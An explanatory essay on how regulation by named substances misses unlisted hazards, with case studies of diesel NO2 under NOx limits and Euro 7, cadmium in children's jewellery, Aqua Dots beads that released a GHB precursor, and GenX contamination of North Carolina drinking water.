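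When Carslaw and colleagues sorted the cars by date of manufacture, NO2 emissions peaked in those built around 2007 and were about a third lower in the newest. The newest cars emitted the highest share of their NOx as NO2, about 30 per cent, but they emitted much less NOx in total. Many Euro 6 cars use selective catalytic reduction, in which a urea solution supplies ammonia that turns NOx into nitrogen and water. Those cars emitted about 60 per cent less NO2 than Euro 6 cars with the main alternative, which traps NOx and releases it later for treatment.

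The stricter limit on total NOx therefore brought NO2 down without anyone adding NO2 to the list, but only with Euro 6, and results still varied between makers. The worst group of Euro 6 diesel cars emitted 17 times as much NOx as the best. Some of the cleanest groups also had a low NO2 share, so a maker could keep both down. The drop in NO2 with mileage may increase particle emissions, because a worn catalyst gives the filter less NO2 with which to burn soot, but Carslaw and colleagues could not test this.

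Street NO2 was also higher than regulators had planned because diesel cars emitted far more NOx on the road than in the laboratory, in Volkswagen's case because of fraud. Those failures to measure total NOx correctly are separate from the problem of certifying cars only on that total.

### How much the exhaust share mattered

Kurtenbach and colleagues agree that the NO2 share of exhaust rose, but argue that it explained only a minor part of the NO2 in German cities. Between 2004 and 2009 they measured the air beside main roads in Wuppertal and Hagen. They used measurements from the morning rush hour, when ozone drifting in from outside the street is nearly constant and NOx varies most. When ozone turns NO into NO2, each molecule of NO2 formed uses up one molecule of ozone, so the sum of the two stays the same. If that sum rises as traffic builds up, the extra must be NO2 straight from the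 exhaust. The researchers plotted the sum against NOx, and the slope of the line gave the exhaust's NO2 share.

They found that only about 30 per cent of the NO2 at the two sites came directly from exhaust, and the rest had formed in the air. In Hagen in 2006, the NO2 formed in the air averaged about 24 parts per billion, so even if cars had emitted no NO2, the street would have exceeded the limit of roughly 20 that took effect in 2010.

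The same chemistry explains why cutting NOx lowers NO2 so slowly. On a busy street there is more NO than ozone, so ozone largely limits how much NO2 can form. A moderate cut in NO still leaves enough to react with most of the ozone. Kurtenbach and colleagues calculated that NOx would have to fall from 92 parts per billion to about 35 for Hagen to meet the limit, almost regardless of the NO2 share.

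By their figures, the rising share of NO2 in NOx still played a real part in the problem. In Wuppertal, an earlier study in a road tunnel put the share at 4 per cent in 1997, and their own average for 2004 to 2009 was 13 per cent. At the city's 2007 average of 55 parts per billion of NOx, those shares amount to about 2 and 7 parts per billion of NO2. The difference of 5 is a quarter of the legal limit. This calculation is rough, since a tunnel differs from an open street and sunlight turns some NO2 back into NO. But an extra 5 parts per billion could push a street that was close to the limit over it.

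The German results also provide the best reason to limit total NOx. Much of the NO that leaves a tailpipe becomes NO2 in the air, so a rule that counted only NO2 at the tailpipe would miss most of the problem. In drinking water, measuring a whole class of chemicals together can also reveal ones that nobody thought to look for. For cars, limiting NO2 as well as NOx would have covered both the NO2 that forms in the air and the NO2 that people at the kerb breathe straight from the exhaust.

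### What Euro 7 adds

The latest standard, Euro 7, is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (2024). It applies to new types of car and van from 29 November 2026 and to all new cars and vans from 29 November 2027, with more time for small manufacturers. For buses and trucks, the dates are 29 May 2028 and 29 May 2029.

Euro 7's main addition for cars is a limit on particles from brakes, which even electric cars produce. The EU expects brakes and tyres to account for up to 90 per cent of particles from road transport by 2050, as electric cars replace those with engines. Until the end of 2029, an electric car may emit up to 3 mg/km of brake particles smaller than 10 micrometres across, and other cars up to 7 mg/km. The heaviest vans have higher limits. From 2035 the limit is 3 mg/km for all cars and vans. IGARR's *Update of Euro 7 conditions for testing compliance* (2026) reports that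 the EU proposed new conditions for the compliance test in March 2026.

The regulation as adopted in 2024 included a table of limits on tyre wear, but every cell was blank because a United Nations forum had yet to agree on how to measure the wear. The rules for car tyres take effect from July 2028.

The Euro 7 regulation keeps the Euro 6 exhaust limits for cars and vans, according to *Euro 7*, the European Parliament's summary of the political deal behind the regulation. But the particle count now includes solid particles as small as 10 nanometres across, while the Euro 6 count started at 23 nanometres. A car that emits many particles between those sizes could pass the old test and fail the new one.

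Euro 7 limits ammonia only for buses and trucks, at 60 milligrams per kilowatt-hour of engine work in the laboratory and 85 on the road. Cars and vans have no ammonia limit, although many diesel models use ammonia to remove NOx and some can escape unreacted.

Euro 7 also sets no separate limit on NO2 for any vehicle. It defines nitrogen oxides (NOx) as the sum of NO and NO2 from the tailpipe, and allows a diesel car 80 mg/km of that sum. The on-board monitors it requires in new cars also track only total NOx. The European Commission's *Euro 7 Emission Limits*, part of its original proposal in 2022, would have cut the limit on total NOx for diesel cars to 60 mg/km, without limiting NO2 separately. The two gases can be measured separately, as roadside stations have done for decades. Grange and colleagues warned in 2017 that no one could properly assess new vehicles' effect on NO2 in the street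 as long as those vehicles reported only total NOx.

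## Children's jewellery and toys after limits on lead

In 2008, after a series of scandals over unsafe imports, the US Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act. It limited lead in children's products to 300 parts per million (ppm) by weight, and the limit fell to 100 ppm in August 2011. *Assessment of Lead and Cadmium in Children's Jewelry* (Smith, 2025) reports that a child in Minnesota died of lead poisoning in 2006 after swallowing a jewellery charm. The Act also contained the first explicit federal rule on cadmium, a metal that causes cancer and damages the kidneys, but the rule covered painted toys and not jewellery (MPR News, *U.S. consumer chief warns Asian firms on cadmium use*, 2010). A factory could replace the lead in a child's bracelet with cadmium, and American shops could legally sell the bracelet.

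### Cadmium in the charms

In January 2010 the Associated Press (AP) published tests of 103 pieces of children's jewellery from shops in four states. Jeff Weidenhamer, a chemist at Ashland University in Ohio, measured the metals in each piece. Twelve contained at least 10 per cent cadmium, and the worst contained 91 per cent. Two more had smaller amounts and the other 89 were clean. The AP's article, which Claims Journal republished, does not explain how the reporters picked the pieces, so 12 in 103 is a poor estimate for the whole market.

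Weidenhamer then put ten of the worst pieces in a solution that imitates stomach acid. One charm from Walmart released more cadmium in 24 hours than the World Health Organization considers safe for a 33-pound child over 60 weeks. Pendants based on a Disney film were 25 to 35 per cent cadmium, but none failed the same test.

Claire's, a jewellery chain, had sold a bracelet with two charms that were 89 and 91 per cent cadmium. The company said that accredited laboratories had tested the bracelet to Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) standards and that it had passed. This was apparently true, because those standards covered lead, not cadmium. Walmart pointed out that there was "no required cadmium standard for children's jewelry".

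Cadmium was a known hazard, and regulators could measure it. The handheld X-ray device that CPSC inspectors used to screen products for lead also estimates cadmium, and a laboratory can measure both metals together at little extra cost. The CPSC also had a general power to act against dangerous products. It had received dozens of reports of cadmium over several years but had never recalled a product because of the metal. "We have to try to pick our spots," its director of compliance told the AP, adding that the agency could investigate at most a tenth of the reports it received.

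After the publicity, Walmart and Claire's quickly withdrew the jewellery that the AP had named, although Claire's said it had no reason to think the bracelet unsafe, according to Mines and Communities' *Chinese jeweller allegedly "swaps" one toxic metal for another* (2010). At the end of the month, the CPSC and an importer recalled the Disney film necklaces in the first American recall of jewellery over cadmium.

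### Whether the lead limit caused the switch

The AP found no definitive explanation for the cadmium, but suggested that factories needed a substitute for lead just as the price of cadmium collapsed. Two organisations that each screened more than a thousand children's products a year checked their records for the AP. The share of tests that found more than 300 ppm of cadmium had risen from about 0.5 per cent in 2007 to 2.2 per cent in 2009. Much of one organisation's increase came from toys made of PVC, a plastic that either lead or cadmium can protect from sunlight. The other organisation's president suspected that substitution explained part of the rise.

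Other evidence suggests that manufacturers were already using cadmium for its own advantages. In *China Jewelry Makers Defend Use Of Cadmium*, a metals expert at a factory in Yiwu, a centre of the Chinese jewellery trade, says its use increased around 2003, when its price was also low. Cadmium's melting point is about 100 degrees Celsius lower than that of zinc, the usual non-toxic alternative, so a factory uses less energy and its rubber moulds last longer. Olesen and Hoshiko (2010) report in *An open secret* that manufacturers in the area knew about the health risks and put profit first.

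The 2008 lead limit cannot have caused the choice of metal in the Walmart charms. The factory must have made them before the limit applied, because someone bought them for testing in August 2008, the month the Act became law. Regulators had already been recalling leaded jewellery for several years, however, so makers may have been moving away from lead before the Act.

Factories most likely had both motives. Pressure over lead gave them a reason to stop using it, and cadmium's price and low melting point gave them a reason to choose it over zinc. In an AP report that Newsday carried, Paul Midler, who had worked as a sourcing agent in southern China, suggested that buyers might have asked for lead-free goods without thinking to forbid cadmium. A factory that used cadmium to fill such an order would have done what the buyer asked. Furniture makers had replaced one flame retardant with another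 for much the same reason.

Factories could also meet the lead limit without using cadmium. An American trade association said that its members often chose zinc, and 89 of the AP's 103 pieces contained no cadmium. The lead limit may therefore have reduced total harm even though some factories switched to cadmium. The AP called cadmium more dangerous than lead, but the federal priority list of hazardous substances that it cited ranks lead second and cadmium seventh, according to MJSA's *Laws for Cadmium in Children's Jewelry*. That ranking reflects how often people are exposed to a substance as well as how toxic it is, so it does not show which metal is more dangerous in a bracelet.

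### A voluntary limit instead of a federal one

In May 2010 the Sierra Club and three other groups asked the CPSC to ban metal toy jewellery with more than a trace of cadmium. That October the agency's chairwoman, Inez Tenenbaum, announced that it would give its research to ASTM International, a private body that writes technical standards, and let ASTM set the limits. Gabler reports in *U.S. to let private sector set limits for cadmium in children’s products* that a CPSC spokesman said the law required the agency to let a voluntary body develop a standard.

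In September 2011 the commissioners told their staff to start drafting a federal rule unless ASTM published its standards within three months. ASTM published one for children's jewellery that November and a revised one for toys in December. The toy standard became compulsory in June 2012 under the 2008 Act, while the jewellery standard remained voluntary.

The CPSC staff paper *Petition HP 10-2; Request for Regulations on Cadmium* (Falvey, Hinson and colleagues, 2012) describes the jewellery standard's cadmium tests. A part that contains no more than 300 ppm of cadmium needs no further cadmium test. If a small metal part contains more, a technician shakes it in warm acid for 24 hours to imitate a child swallowing it, and it passes if it releases no more than 200 micrograms of cadmium. A larger part goes into a salt solution to imitate sucking, and passes if it releases no more than 18 micrograms.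 A pendant made mostly of cadmium can therefore pass if it releases little enough of the metal.

The staff preferred to limit how much cadmium a piece releases because they had found no clear relationship between that amount and how much it contains. In one set of tests, earrings with 10,300 ppm of cadmium released 42 micrograms, and a ring with less than half that concentration released 45. The limit the petitioners wanted, no more than "trace amounts", would have been simpler to enforce, since an inspector can check a piece's content in a shop with an X-ray device but has to send it to a laboratory to measure what it releases.

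In June 2012 the staff advised the commissioners to end the petition. Inspectors had screened 928 pieces of children's jewellery in 139 shops over two years and tested samples from importers. They found only three children's products that released more cadmium than the new limit allowed. In import screening, 12 styles of children's jewellery exceeded the standard's threshold in the 2010 fiscal year, roughly 2 per cent of those screened. The number fell to five the next year, about 0.5 per cent, and to none in the first part of 2012. For most of that time inspectors recorded only pieces with more than 2 per cent cadmium, so the figures leave out less contaminated pieces.

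Most of the decline came before ASTM had published anything. Bad publicity and the threat of recalls and lawsuits probably did more at first than the written limit. In California, a non-profit brought claims under Proposition 65, the state's chemical warning law. According to the Associated Press (2018), 36 companies, including Gap and Target, settled and agreed not to sell jewellery with more than 0.03 per cent cadmium. The CPSC still had no compulsory cadmium limit for jewellery.

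### What Washington State found later

Washington State limits cadmium in children's products to 40 ppm. In September and October 2015 its Department of Ecology bought 159 pieces of inexpensive children's jewellery from 15 large shops near Puget Sound and three online retailers. Sekerak (2016), in *Cadmium and Other Metals in Children’s Jewelry*, explains that staff took the jewellery apart into 893 components and screened each with X-rays. They then sent a laboratory 38 samples from the components in which the screening had detected cadmium or more than 90 ppm of lead. The laboratory found cadmium in 68 per cent of the samples, but this doesn't show how common cadmium was in the jewellery on sale, because the samples came only from components that the screening had flagged.

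Four pendants from necklaces sold with girls' dresses were between 39.7 and 98.4 per cent cadmium. According to Product Safety Letter's *Washington State Reports on Kids' Jewelry Scrutiny* (2016), the state bought 27 sets of clothing with jewellery, and five had high levels of lead or cadmium. The state reported no "concerning levels" in the 132 pieces sold on their own. In 2011, CPSC inspectors had already found excessive lead in three necklaces attached to children's clothes.

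In late 2018 the department looked again for the products that had failed. It could not find any with the same product codes, so it bought 78 similar items, about half of them clothes with jewellery attached. Nelson (2023), in *Cadmium and Other Metals in Children’s Jewelry 2018, Follow-up Study*, reports that 11 of the 38 samples sent to the laboratory exceeded the state's cadmium limit. Eight were close to the limit, at 51 to 109 ppm, but three were more than half cadmium. These results cannot show whether the overall market had improved since 2015, because the department chose items like those that had failed and tested mainly the suspicious parts.

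The same study found a bracelet, sold with a child's dress, in which one part was 51 per cent lead, even though a compulsory federal limit on lead had been in force for a decade. A federal limit on cadmium would have let the CPSC treat the worst necklaces as violations without first proving them dangerous, but it would not have kept all of them out of the shops. In 2025 the department planned to buy about 50 more cheap items and test them for both metals.

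None of these tests identified a child injured by cadmium. Cadmium builds up in the body and causes harm slowly, so the absence of known victims is weak evidence that the jewellery was harmless.

### Beads that released a sedative

The injuries from Aqua Dots appeared within hours. Aqua Dots was a craft kit of small coloured beads that stuck together when a child sprayed them with water. Moose Enterprises made it, and Spin Master, a Toronto toy company, began selling it in the United States in April 2007. Easterbrook (2011) explains in a federal appeal court opinion, *In the Matter of Aqua Dots Products Liability Litigation*, that Moose had hired a Chinese company to produce the beads. The contractor replaced the specified adhesive ingredient, 1,5-pentanediol, with a related chemical, 1,4-butanediol. The body turns 1,4-butanediol into gamma-hydroxybutyrate (GHB), a sedative that can cause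 unconsciousness and death.

On 7 November 2007 Spin Master and the CPSC recalled about 4.2 million Aqua Dots kits. The CPSC's *Spin Master Recalls Aqua Dots* (2007) describes two children who fell into comas after swallowing beads, one of whom spent five days in hospital. About three million of the kits were still unsold. Customers returned roughly 600,000 of the million or more they had bought.

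Suchard, Nizkorodov and Wilkinson, in *1,4-Butanediol Content of Aqua Dots Children’s Craft Toy Beads*, tested beads from a kit they bought online five days after the recall. They soaked the beads in water and analysed the solution with an instrument that separates the chemicals in a mixture and identifies each by its mass. The substitute, 1,4-butanediol, made up 13.7 per cent of a bead's weight, or about 10.8 milligrams. They found no trace of the intended ingredient, 1,5-pentanediol. Price may have been the motive for the substitution, since 1,4-butanediol cost $1,350 to $2,800 a tonne and 1,5-pentanediol cost $9,700.

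They also estimated how many beads would poison a child. They put an overdose at 46 to 124 milligrams of 1,4-butanediol per kilogram of body weight, based on reports about GHB and a related prescription medicine. At 10.8 milligrams per bead, that is about 4 to 11 beads per kilogram, or roughly 50 to 140 beads for a two-year-old weighing 12 kilograms. That many beads would fit in a tablespoon. The range is uncertain, partly because some of the figures came from a website about recreational drugs. A seven-year-old in London stopped breathing after eating what she later said were about 80 beads, a dose somewhat below the range.

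### What the tests before the recall had covered

CPSC's *Spin Master, Inc. and Spin Master, Ltd., Provisional Acceptance of a Settlement* (2011) gives both sides' accounts of what happened before the recall. Spin Master maintained that the kits had passed every test that American and Canadian law required, including one for lead, before it paid for an extra test in which a laboratory fed the product to animals to check for acute poisoning.

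| Date in 2007 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Spin Master starts selling the kits |
| 6 June | It hires a laboratory to do the animal test |
| 10 August | The laboratory reports that the product is not toxic |
| Mid-October | Spin Master has reports of children and a dog needing emergency treatment, according to CPSC staff |
| 18 October | It learns that the manufacturer has changed the ingredient |
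| 25 October | It receives a toxicologist's opinion that the beads would be safe even if a child ate as many as 50 |
| 5 November | CPSC staff tell Spin Master about a child who fell ill |
| 7 November | Spin Master recalls the kits |

CPSC staff called the toxicity testing inadequate. They argued that the reports of sick children suggested the product was toxic whatever the tests had found, but they did not identify a particular mistake by the laboratory. Spin Master partly agreed, saying it became clear after the recall that the laboratories had not done the animal tests to a professional standard.

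The toxicologist also advised that no American rule banned or restricted the use of any of the ingredients in consumer products. That was correct according to the lists, but it offered little reassurance about a chemical that the body turns into a sedative. The supposedly safe limit of 50 beads was near the bottom of Suchard and colleagues' range for a toddler.

Aqua Dots is only partly a case of an omitted hazard, because an ingredient was also changed without notice. A pass for one formula does not show that another is safe, and the settlement gives no date for the change, so it is unclear which formula the laboratory tested. American law also bans any children's product that exposes a child to a toxic substance, whether or not a rule names the chemical. The law therefore covered acute poisoning, and a sound test of the new beads should have found that they were toxic.

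A laboratory that knew the intended recipe could have caught the change with a simpler check, without anyone suspecting GHB. It would have looked for 1,5-pentanediol and found none. But Spin Master, which sold the beads, said the manufacturer kept the composition secret from it, so Spin Master could not have ordered that check without first getting the recipe.

### Safety duties that need no list

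American law requires makers, importers and retailers to report a dangerous product to the CPSC immediately (within 24 hours). According to CPSC's *Spin Master Agrees to $1.3 Million Civil Penalty* (2011), a firm must report once it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. It must also report a product that breaks a specific safety rule. The first two conditions apply even when the hazard is not on any list.

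CPSC staff alleged that Spin Master had enough information to require a report in October 2007 and knowingly failed to make one. The company denied this but agreed in October 2011 to pay $1.3 million, which also settled the charge that it had sold a banned hazardous substance. Kelley Drye's *Third Largest Toy-Related Fine Issued By CPSC* ranks the penalty third among the agency's fines over toys. Spin Master said it had sold about 1.34 million kits at $17 to $30 each, so the penalty was just under a dollar a kit. The agency has since agreed to much larger penalties, including $14.15 million in CPSC's *Proposed Settlement Agreement, Stipulation, Order and Judgement, etc.; The Clorox Company* (2026).

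The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, requires more before a sale. Companies may sell only safe consumer products, and the regulation covers risks that more specific EU laws do not. A maker must analyse a product's possible risks before selling it and keep a record of the analysis. If the product later causes a serious accident, the maker must notify the authorities without undue delay, much as the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents. As under other EU product laws, meeting a recognised standard creates a presumption of safety only for the risks the standard covers, and authorities can still act if they have evidence that the product is dangerous.

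Neither system requires a particular measurement for a hazard that nobody has listed. The American reporting duty starts when a firm receives worrying information, which may come from a test but often comes from an injury. The European risk analysis comes earlier, but the maker decides which risks to consider and how to investigate them. A maker that had never heard of 1,4-butanediol could therefore leave it out of an honest analysis.

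Water beads, which swell when wet, are a more recent example of injuries coming before the rules that address them. Schuh, Olson and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Beads, Big Problems*, cite an estimate that the beads caused more than 8,000 visits to American emergency departments between 2017 and 2022. The toy standard already had a requirement for materials that expand, but CPSC concedes in *Safety Standard for Toys*, a notice on new requirements for water beads, that the standard's general warnings did not address all the known hazards.

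### Whether liability makes firms look

Defenders of general duties can reply that a firm facing penalties and lawsuits has good reason to look for hazards before anyone gets hurt. Spin Master paid for a toxicity test that it said the law did not require, although the laboratory did the test badly and sales had already begun. Jewellery makers seem to have cut their use of cadmium before any standard required it. A general duty can also apply to every product at once, whereas a committee has to take up hazards one by one.

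The duty to report hazards could also discourage a firm from looking for them, because a bad test result may force it to report and recall its own product. American law reduces this incentive by treating a company as knowing what it would have learned by taking reasonable care. But a court has to decide afterwards what reasonable care required. In the jewellery case, the seller could credibly argue that it had taken reasonable care, because an accredited laboratory had found no excess lead.

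Lawsuits by Aqua Dots buyers whose children were unharmed added little pressure. The appeal court refused to let these buyers sue as a group, mainly because they could already get refunds. Judge Easterbrook also noted that states might differ on whether a distributor should pay punitive damages for a foreign supplier's unauthorised substitution.

Liability works best when someone can connect an injury to a product. Doctors found GHB in samples from some of the children who had eaten the beads, and the toy was off the market within weeks. Someone who develops kidney disease decades after sucking a cadmium charm would have almost no chance of tracing the disease to the charm. Under Proposition 65, a group can bring a claim over exposure without finding anyone who is ill. That made the law effective against cadmium jewellery, but it applies only to chemicals on California's list.

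## Drinking water and the fluorinated chemicals no rule named

Slow harm from drinking water is as hard to trace as slow harm from cadmium, so people depend on someone testing the water. In the United States, a public water supply meets the federal standards if it stays within the limit for every contaminant that has one. Until April 2024, no federal limit covered any of the per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), a family of thousands of synthetic chemicals used in non-stick coatings, stain-resistant fabrics and firefighting foam. PFAS break down very slowly because the bonds between their carbon and fluorine atoms are strong. Around Wilmington, North Carolina, some 200,000 people drank water containing high levels of one of them, GenX, and those levels broke no federal limit.

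### One limit and one method for each contaminant

Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, the EPA usually sets a "maximum contaminant level" for each substance it decides to regulate, which is the highest concentration a supplier may deliver to any user. Laboratories measure each substance with a method written for it. A technician separates the chemicals in a sample, looks for the signal that substance should give, and compares it with the signal from a reference standard, which contains a known amount of the pure chemical. EPA (2018) calls this targeted analysis and notes that researchers must know in advance which chemical they are looking for. The result normally doesn't show other chemicals in the sample.

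That became a problem as manufacturers changed the PFAS they made. Evidence of harm had built up against the older compounds with long carbon chains, especially PFOA and PFOS, and American companies voluntarily stopped making some of them. They moved to shorter molecules and to chemicals with oxygen atoms in the chain, such as GenX, which began replacing PFOA around 2009. Companies had to give the EPA the structures of their new chemicals but could mark them confidential, so outside scientists often did not know what to test for.

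### A river above and below a factory

In 2012 two EPA chemists, Mark Strynar and Andy Lindstrom, began sampling the Cape Fear River near Fayetteville Works, a chemical plant that had made PFOA. DuPont built the plant in the 1970s, and its spin-off Chemours later took it over. Strynar told Clabby, who reported the story for North Carolina Health News, that new chemicals are most likely to turn up near the places that make or use them. The chemists took samples at intervals along the river and looked for chemicals that appeared downstream of the discharge but not upstream. They then identified them with a high-resolution mass spectrometer, an instrument that weighs molecules very precisely.

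One of them was GenX, which nobody had detected in the environment before. Strynar and Lindstrom confirmed its structure from a description that DuPont had filed with regulators in West Virginia. They presented the work at scientific meetings in 2012 and 2014 and published it in 2015.

Detlef Knappe, an environmental engineer at North Carolina State University, was meanwhile trying to trace bromide in the same river, according to NC State's *Finding GenX*. Bromide reacts during disinfection to form toxic by-products. Between June and December 2013, his team sampled the river water entering three treatment plants. Sun, Arevalo and colleagues report what they and the EPA chemists found in those samples in *Legacy and Emerging Perfluoroalkyl Substances Are Important Drinking Water Contaminants*. At the Wilmington plant, downstream of the factory, GenX averaged 631 nanograms per litre (parts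 per trillion) and reached about 4,500. The older PFAS they measured averaged 79 combined, so GenX made up almost 90 per cent of the PFAS that they could quantify.

The federal government had already checked the Wilmington plant for older PFAS under a programme that monitors contaminants with no legal limit, and had found low levels. Sun and colleagues got consistent results for those compounds. But the programme also worked from a list, which did not include GenX.

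On one day in August 2014, the researchers tracked GenX through the treatment plant and found that ozone, settling tanks, a biological filter, ultraviolet light and chlorine did not measurably reduce it. Powdered carbon, a common treatment for PFAS, also worked less well on GenX than on PFOA, the chemical GenX replaced. In a laboratory test, a heavy dose of carbon removed more than 80 per cent of PFOA and similar long-chain acids in an hour, but less than 40 per cent of GenX and most related compounds.

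Publication alone changed little. Knappe emailed his results to state and local officials in November 2016 and again in March 2017, and nobody replied. *GenX and other Recently Detected Drinking Water Contaminants* (Hopkins, 2018) dates full public and official awareness to 8 June 2017, when the Wilmington *Star-News* ran a story. Later that month Chemours agreed to stop releasing process wastewater containing GenX into the river, and levels in the area's drinking water fell sharply.

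Chemours also disclosed that GenX was a by-product of another process at the plant. Knappe concluded that GenX had been in the river since 1980, long before anyone sold it as a substitute for PFOA. The move away from PFOA therefore cannot explain all the GenX in Wilmington's water, although it explains why a chemical with so little published research was in commercial use.

### What 631 parts per trillion meant

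No federal standard for GenX existed when Sun and colleagues published their figures in November 2016. The nearest benchmark was the EPA's nonbinding health advisory of 70 parts per trillion for PFOA and PFOS combined, issued that May, after the sampling. Wilmington's water would have met the advisory on average, because its PFOA and PFOS levels were each too low to measure reliably. The table compares the GenX average with that advisory and with two later benchmarks for GenX itself.

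| Benchmark | What it covers | Parts per trillion | Wilmington's GenX average as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA advisory, 2016 | PFOA plus PFOS | 70 | 9 |
| North Carolina's provisional goal, 2017 | GenX | 140 | 4.5 |
| Federal limit adopted in 2024 | GenX | 10 | 63 |

Comparing 631 with 70 showed that the water contained a close chemical relative of two suspect compounds, at a concentration that would have caused alarm if it had been either of them. That was a good reason to investigate, and almost the only evidence Knappe's team had. But equal weights of two chemicals can do very different amounts of harm, so the ratio of nine does not mean that the water was nine times as dangerous as the advisory allowed. PFOA and PFOS take four to five years to fall by half in the human body, and nobody had measured the figure for GenX. A 2017 mouse study by the toxicologist Jamie DeWitt suggested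 that GenX leaves the body sooner than PFOA and may be less potent, though it caused some of the same changes. Chemours maintained that the amounts released were small and posed no threat to health.

North Carolina's goal for GenX was 14 times the later federal limit. The state set its goal within weeks, using toxicity studies that a Dutch public health institute had summarised. The same concentration in Wilmington's water would have seemed much less serious to someone using the state's goal than to someone using the federal limit.

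### Finding a chemical without knowing its name

In non-targeted analysis, the method Strynar and Lindstrom used, chemists look for whatever compounds a sample contains instead of for named substances. They separate the compounds and record a mass for each. High resolution matters because atoms do not weigh whole numbers of units. A hydrogen atom weighs slightly more than one unit and a fluorine atom slightly less than 19. The acid form of GenX, which has six carbon atoms, one hydrogen, eleven fluorine and three oxygen, weighs about 329.975 units, while a compound of 19 carbon atoms, 22 hydrogen and five oxygen weighs about 330.147. A coarse instrument would record both as 330, but a precise one can separate them. A mass just below a whole number suggests that the molecule contains a lot of fluorine.

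Next the chemist discards whatever also appears in the upstream sample and works out which combinations of atoms could give each remaining mass. The chemist then breaks the molecule up in the instrument, infers from the fragments how its atoms fit together, and has to confirm the proposed structure, ideally with a reference standard. For GenX, DuPont's filing confirmed the structure. "Up to that point we were still grasping at straws," Strynar told Clabby.

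Without such confirmation, a chemical's identity stays uncertain. A formula can fit several isomers, molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements and so the same mass. McCord and Strynar (2019), in *Identification of Per and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances in the Cape Fear River*, found 37 formulas that covered 58 isomers.

The quantities are also rough, because different compounds give signals of different strengths at the same concentration, and a chemist without a reference standard cannot reliably convert a signal into an amount. In the 2014 samples from Wilmington, three compounds related to GenX gave larger signals than GenX did, but Sun and colleagues had no standards for them and could report only the size of the signals. *Raw Measurements and Predicted Concentrations for Water Samples from Cape Fear Watershed*, a later EPA dataset on the river, still combined measured concentrations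 with estimated ones.

Mass spectrometry also does not show whether a chemical is toxic. DeWitt said she would not have tested GenX when she did without the chemists' discovery, so the evidence about harm came after the evidence about exposure. Open-ended evaluations of AI systems also search without a fixed list, and they can find behaviour whose danger is just as unclear.

Even a search without a list of chemicals depends on what researchers choose to look at. Strynar and Lindstrom had reason to suspect one factory, and they could ignore compounds that also appeared in a sample taken upstream. High-resolution instruments detect both natural and synthetic compounds, but PFAS were unusually easy to pick out because fluorine gives them distinctive masses. A dangerous chemical with an ordinary mass, released from many small sources along a river, would be much harder to notice.

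### Counting fluorine

A group measure avoids the problem of identity by measuring one feature that a whole class shares. For PFAS the feature is fluorine attached to carbon. The laboratory removes fluoride and other inorganic fluorine from the sample, burns what is left, and measures the fluorine that this releases. It can then find how much of the total the named compounds explain, a calculation that *Evaluation and comparison of tools used to quantify aggregate PFAS exposure* calls the fluorine mass balance:

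*U* = *T* − (*f*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>*c*<sub>2</sub> + … + *f*<sub>n</sub>*c*<sub>n</sub>)

Here *T* is the total organic fluorine, *c*<sub>i</sub> is the concentration of a named compound, *f*<sub>i</sub> is the fraction of that compound's weight that is fluorine, and *U* is the unidentified remainder. GenX is about 63 per cent fluorine by weight, so Wilmington's 631 nanograms per litre would contribute about 400 nanograms of fluorine per litre. A laboratory that tested only for the older compounds would have counted this fluorine as part of *U*.

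In *Suspect Screening for PFAS in Groundwater with an Accessible LC–MS Workflow*, Menezes and colleagues applied the method to groundwater, testing for 25 named PFAS. The table shows their results for three samples as percentages of the total organic fluorine in each.

| Sample | Total organic fluorine | Explained by 25 named PFAS | Unidentified remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 41.7 | 58.3 |
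| 4 | 100 | 92.8 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 100 | 67.8 | 32.2 |

The 25 listed PFAS accounted for nearly all the fluorine in sample 4 but less than half of it in sample 3. A wider search of the same samples, reported in the later paper, identified six PFAS outside the 25. Their amounts could not be determined, so it is unclear how much of the remaining fluorine they explain.

The unexplained remainder varies just as widely elsewhere. *Beyond Known PFAS*, a 2026 review, gives a range of 9 to 98.5 per cent of the extractable organic fluorine in water, soil and living things. Not all of this is PFAS, because some medicines and pesticides also contain organic fluorine. *Further Insight into Extractable (Organo)fluorine Mass Balance Analysis of Tap Water* reports that named compounds left more than 64 per cent of the organic fluorine in Shanghai tap water unexplained. The researchers also found two inorganic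 fluorine compounds in the water, which may account for some of the unexplained fluorine. A large remainder is a reason to look further, but it does not show that the water is harmful. A total can also hide a toxic compound, as total nitrogen oxides hid nitrogen dioxide in diesel exhaust.

Group measures can also be too insensitive for drinking water. *Identification and quantification of PFAS in the tap water* reports on 74 samples from 28 homes in the French city of Besançon. Its measure of organic fluorine could not quantify anything below 2,000 nanograms per litre, and every sample fell below that. Yet tests for 65 individual compounds found totals of 538 to 3,805 nanograms per litre. Most of this was trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), which is half fluorine by weight. If nearly all of the highest total was TFA, it contained only about 1,900 nanograms of fluorine per litre, just too little for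 the group measure to quantify.

The Besançon water met the EU limit of 100 nanograms per litre for the sum of twenty named PFAS. The sum was at most 77.7 nanograms per litre, but TFA is not one of the twenty. The EU's 2020 Drinking Water Directive also provides for a limit of 500 nanograms per litre on all PFAS together, and lets member states apply either limit or both. Every Besançon sample would exceed 500 if TFA counted towards that total. Even a limit on the whole group depends on how PFAS are defined, and scientists and regulators define them differently. The definition the EPA used for its most recent final list of candidates for regulation excludes TFA.

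### Fifteen years from candidate to limit

American law has a procedure for adding contaminants to the list. EPA (2026) sets it out in a proposal that the agency published on 1 July 2026:

1. Every five years the EPA publishes a candidate list of unregulated contaminants that it knows or expects to occur in public water supplies.
2. Every five years it also requires suppliers to test for a selection of unregulated contaminants, to find out how often they occur and at what levels.
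3. On the same cycle it decides whether to regulate at least five of the candidates. To regulate one, it must conclude that the contaminant may harm health, that it occurs often enough and at levels that matter for public health, and that a rule offers a meaningful chance to reduce the risk.
4. If it decides to regulate a contaminant, it proposes a limit, takes public comments and issues a final rule.

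PFOA and PFOS were added to EPA's list of candidates for regulation in 2009. According to the agency's *Rescission of Regulatory Determinations and Removal of Related Provisions for Four PFAS* (2026), it proposed to regulate them in 2020, made that decision final in 2021, proposed limits in 2023 and adopted those limits in April 2024. Suppliers have until 2029 to comply, 20 years after the two chemicals were listed.

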